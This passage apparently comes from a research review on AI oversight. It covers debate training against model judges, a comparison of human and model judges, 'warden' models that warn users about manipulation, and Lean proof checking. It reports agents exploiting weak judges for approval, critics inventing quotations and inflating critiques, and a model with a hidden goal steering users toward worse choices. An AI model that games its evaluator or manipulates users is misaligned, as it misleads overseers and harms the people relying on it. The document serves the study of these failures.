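In the later stages of baseline training, accuracy fell while approval rose. If both stayed above one half, each change increased the square root, so discernment must have fallen faster than the MCC.

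With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the agent's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch on the critic, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge, though it less easily explains the higher peak.

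The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The same kind of agent exploited this judge sooner, which is fairly direct evidence that a weaker evaluator makes persuasion more rewarding. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the agent rebut the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with only a critic. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, where a single critique was already enough to keep the judge reliable.

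The debaters did not become more honest. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the agent had misread the problem, and the agent replied in bold type and capitals. The judge still did better when it saw both sides, perhaps because the agent could expose the critic's false claims.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to persuade. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The judge would then accept fewer wrong solutions, but only because it would reject nearly all solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the models can say.

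### Human judges and model judges

Most of these judges were language models, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The human part of the study involved 507 people across five experiments.

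| Judge | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's verdicts, while consultancy did not. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing because the reported percentages suggest the group had only 92 people. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when more confident people's votes counted for more.

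The human judges' confidence was also more informative than confidence in the coding study. Across two of the human experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Developers could use such ratings to decide which verdicts to train on, although this would discard most of the verdicts.

The comparison doesn't establish that people are better judges of debate than models. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, which left them less room to improve. The researchers also didn't control the gap between judge and debater, and people differ from models in much more than capability. Judges chose between two statements, so their accuracy is not a direct measure of how often they would accept a wrong answer presented alone.

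### A warning to the person being persuaded

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler aid. A separate model, the warden, reads the conversation and privately warns the user if the AI seems to be manipulating them, but it can't block or change anything. In the main experiment, 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in while talking to Gemini 3 Flash. In half of the conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and less capable model.

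The warden reduced the manipulative model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but reduced the success rate of honest assistants by only 8.6 percentage points. People therefore resisted bad advice more than good advice, although the warden made them somewhat too cautious. For example, when an honest assistant discussed the trade-offs between two job candidates, the warden sometimes misclassified this as steering.

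The researchers varied the warden's capability in simulations where language models played the users. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A weak warden gave most of the benefit of a strong one, perhaps because noticing that someone is pushing a particular option requires much less skill than finding a flaw in their work. Instructing the simulated users to be sceptical also worked fairly well, so some of the protection may come from general wariness.

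The manipulators were told to mislead but were not trained against the warden. Training on approval could teach an agent to avoid whatever sets off a warning, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot kept using the kind of manipulation that their filter was worse at catching.

### Checks that ignore rhetoric

When an agent writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Confident comments and elegant prose don't affect the check. Unless the checker has a fault, its false-acceptance rate for a formally stated theorem is zero however capable the agent is, so the payoff from persuasion is also zero.

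Suppose a company releases several hundred mathematics papers written by a model, and only some of them come with Lean proofs. Readers have to check the proofs in the other papers for errors themselves, and few people could do that for so many papers. For the Lean proofs, readers only need to trust the checker and confirm that the Lean statement means what the paper claims. Confirming this still requires expertise, because a model could prove a weaker theorem than the one the paper's introduction describes.

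A developer who rewarded only formal proofs would also reject every correct argument that the model had failed to formalise. In the approval model, this eliminates f but raises r, the rate of mistaken rejections. That may be worthwhile in mathematics, where a model can learn to write formal proofs. Formal proof isn't an option for a policy recommendation or a summary of a long document, because nobody can state in advance exactly what a correct one must satisfy. Software falls in between, because tests are also unaffected by rhetoric but cover only the cases someone thought to include, and can themselves be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in their programming benchmark.
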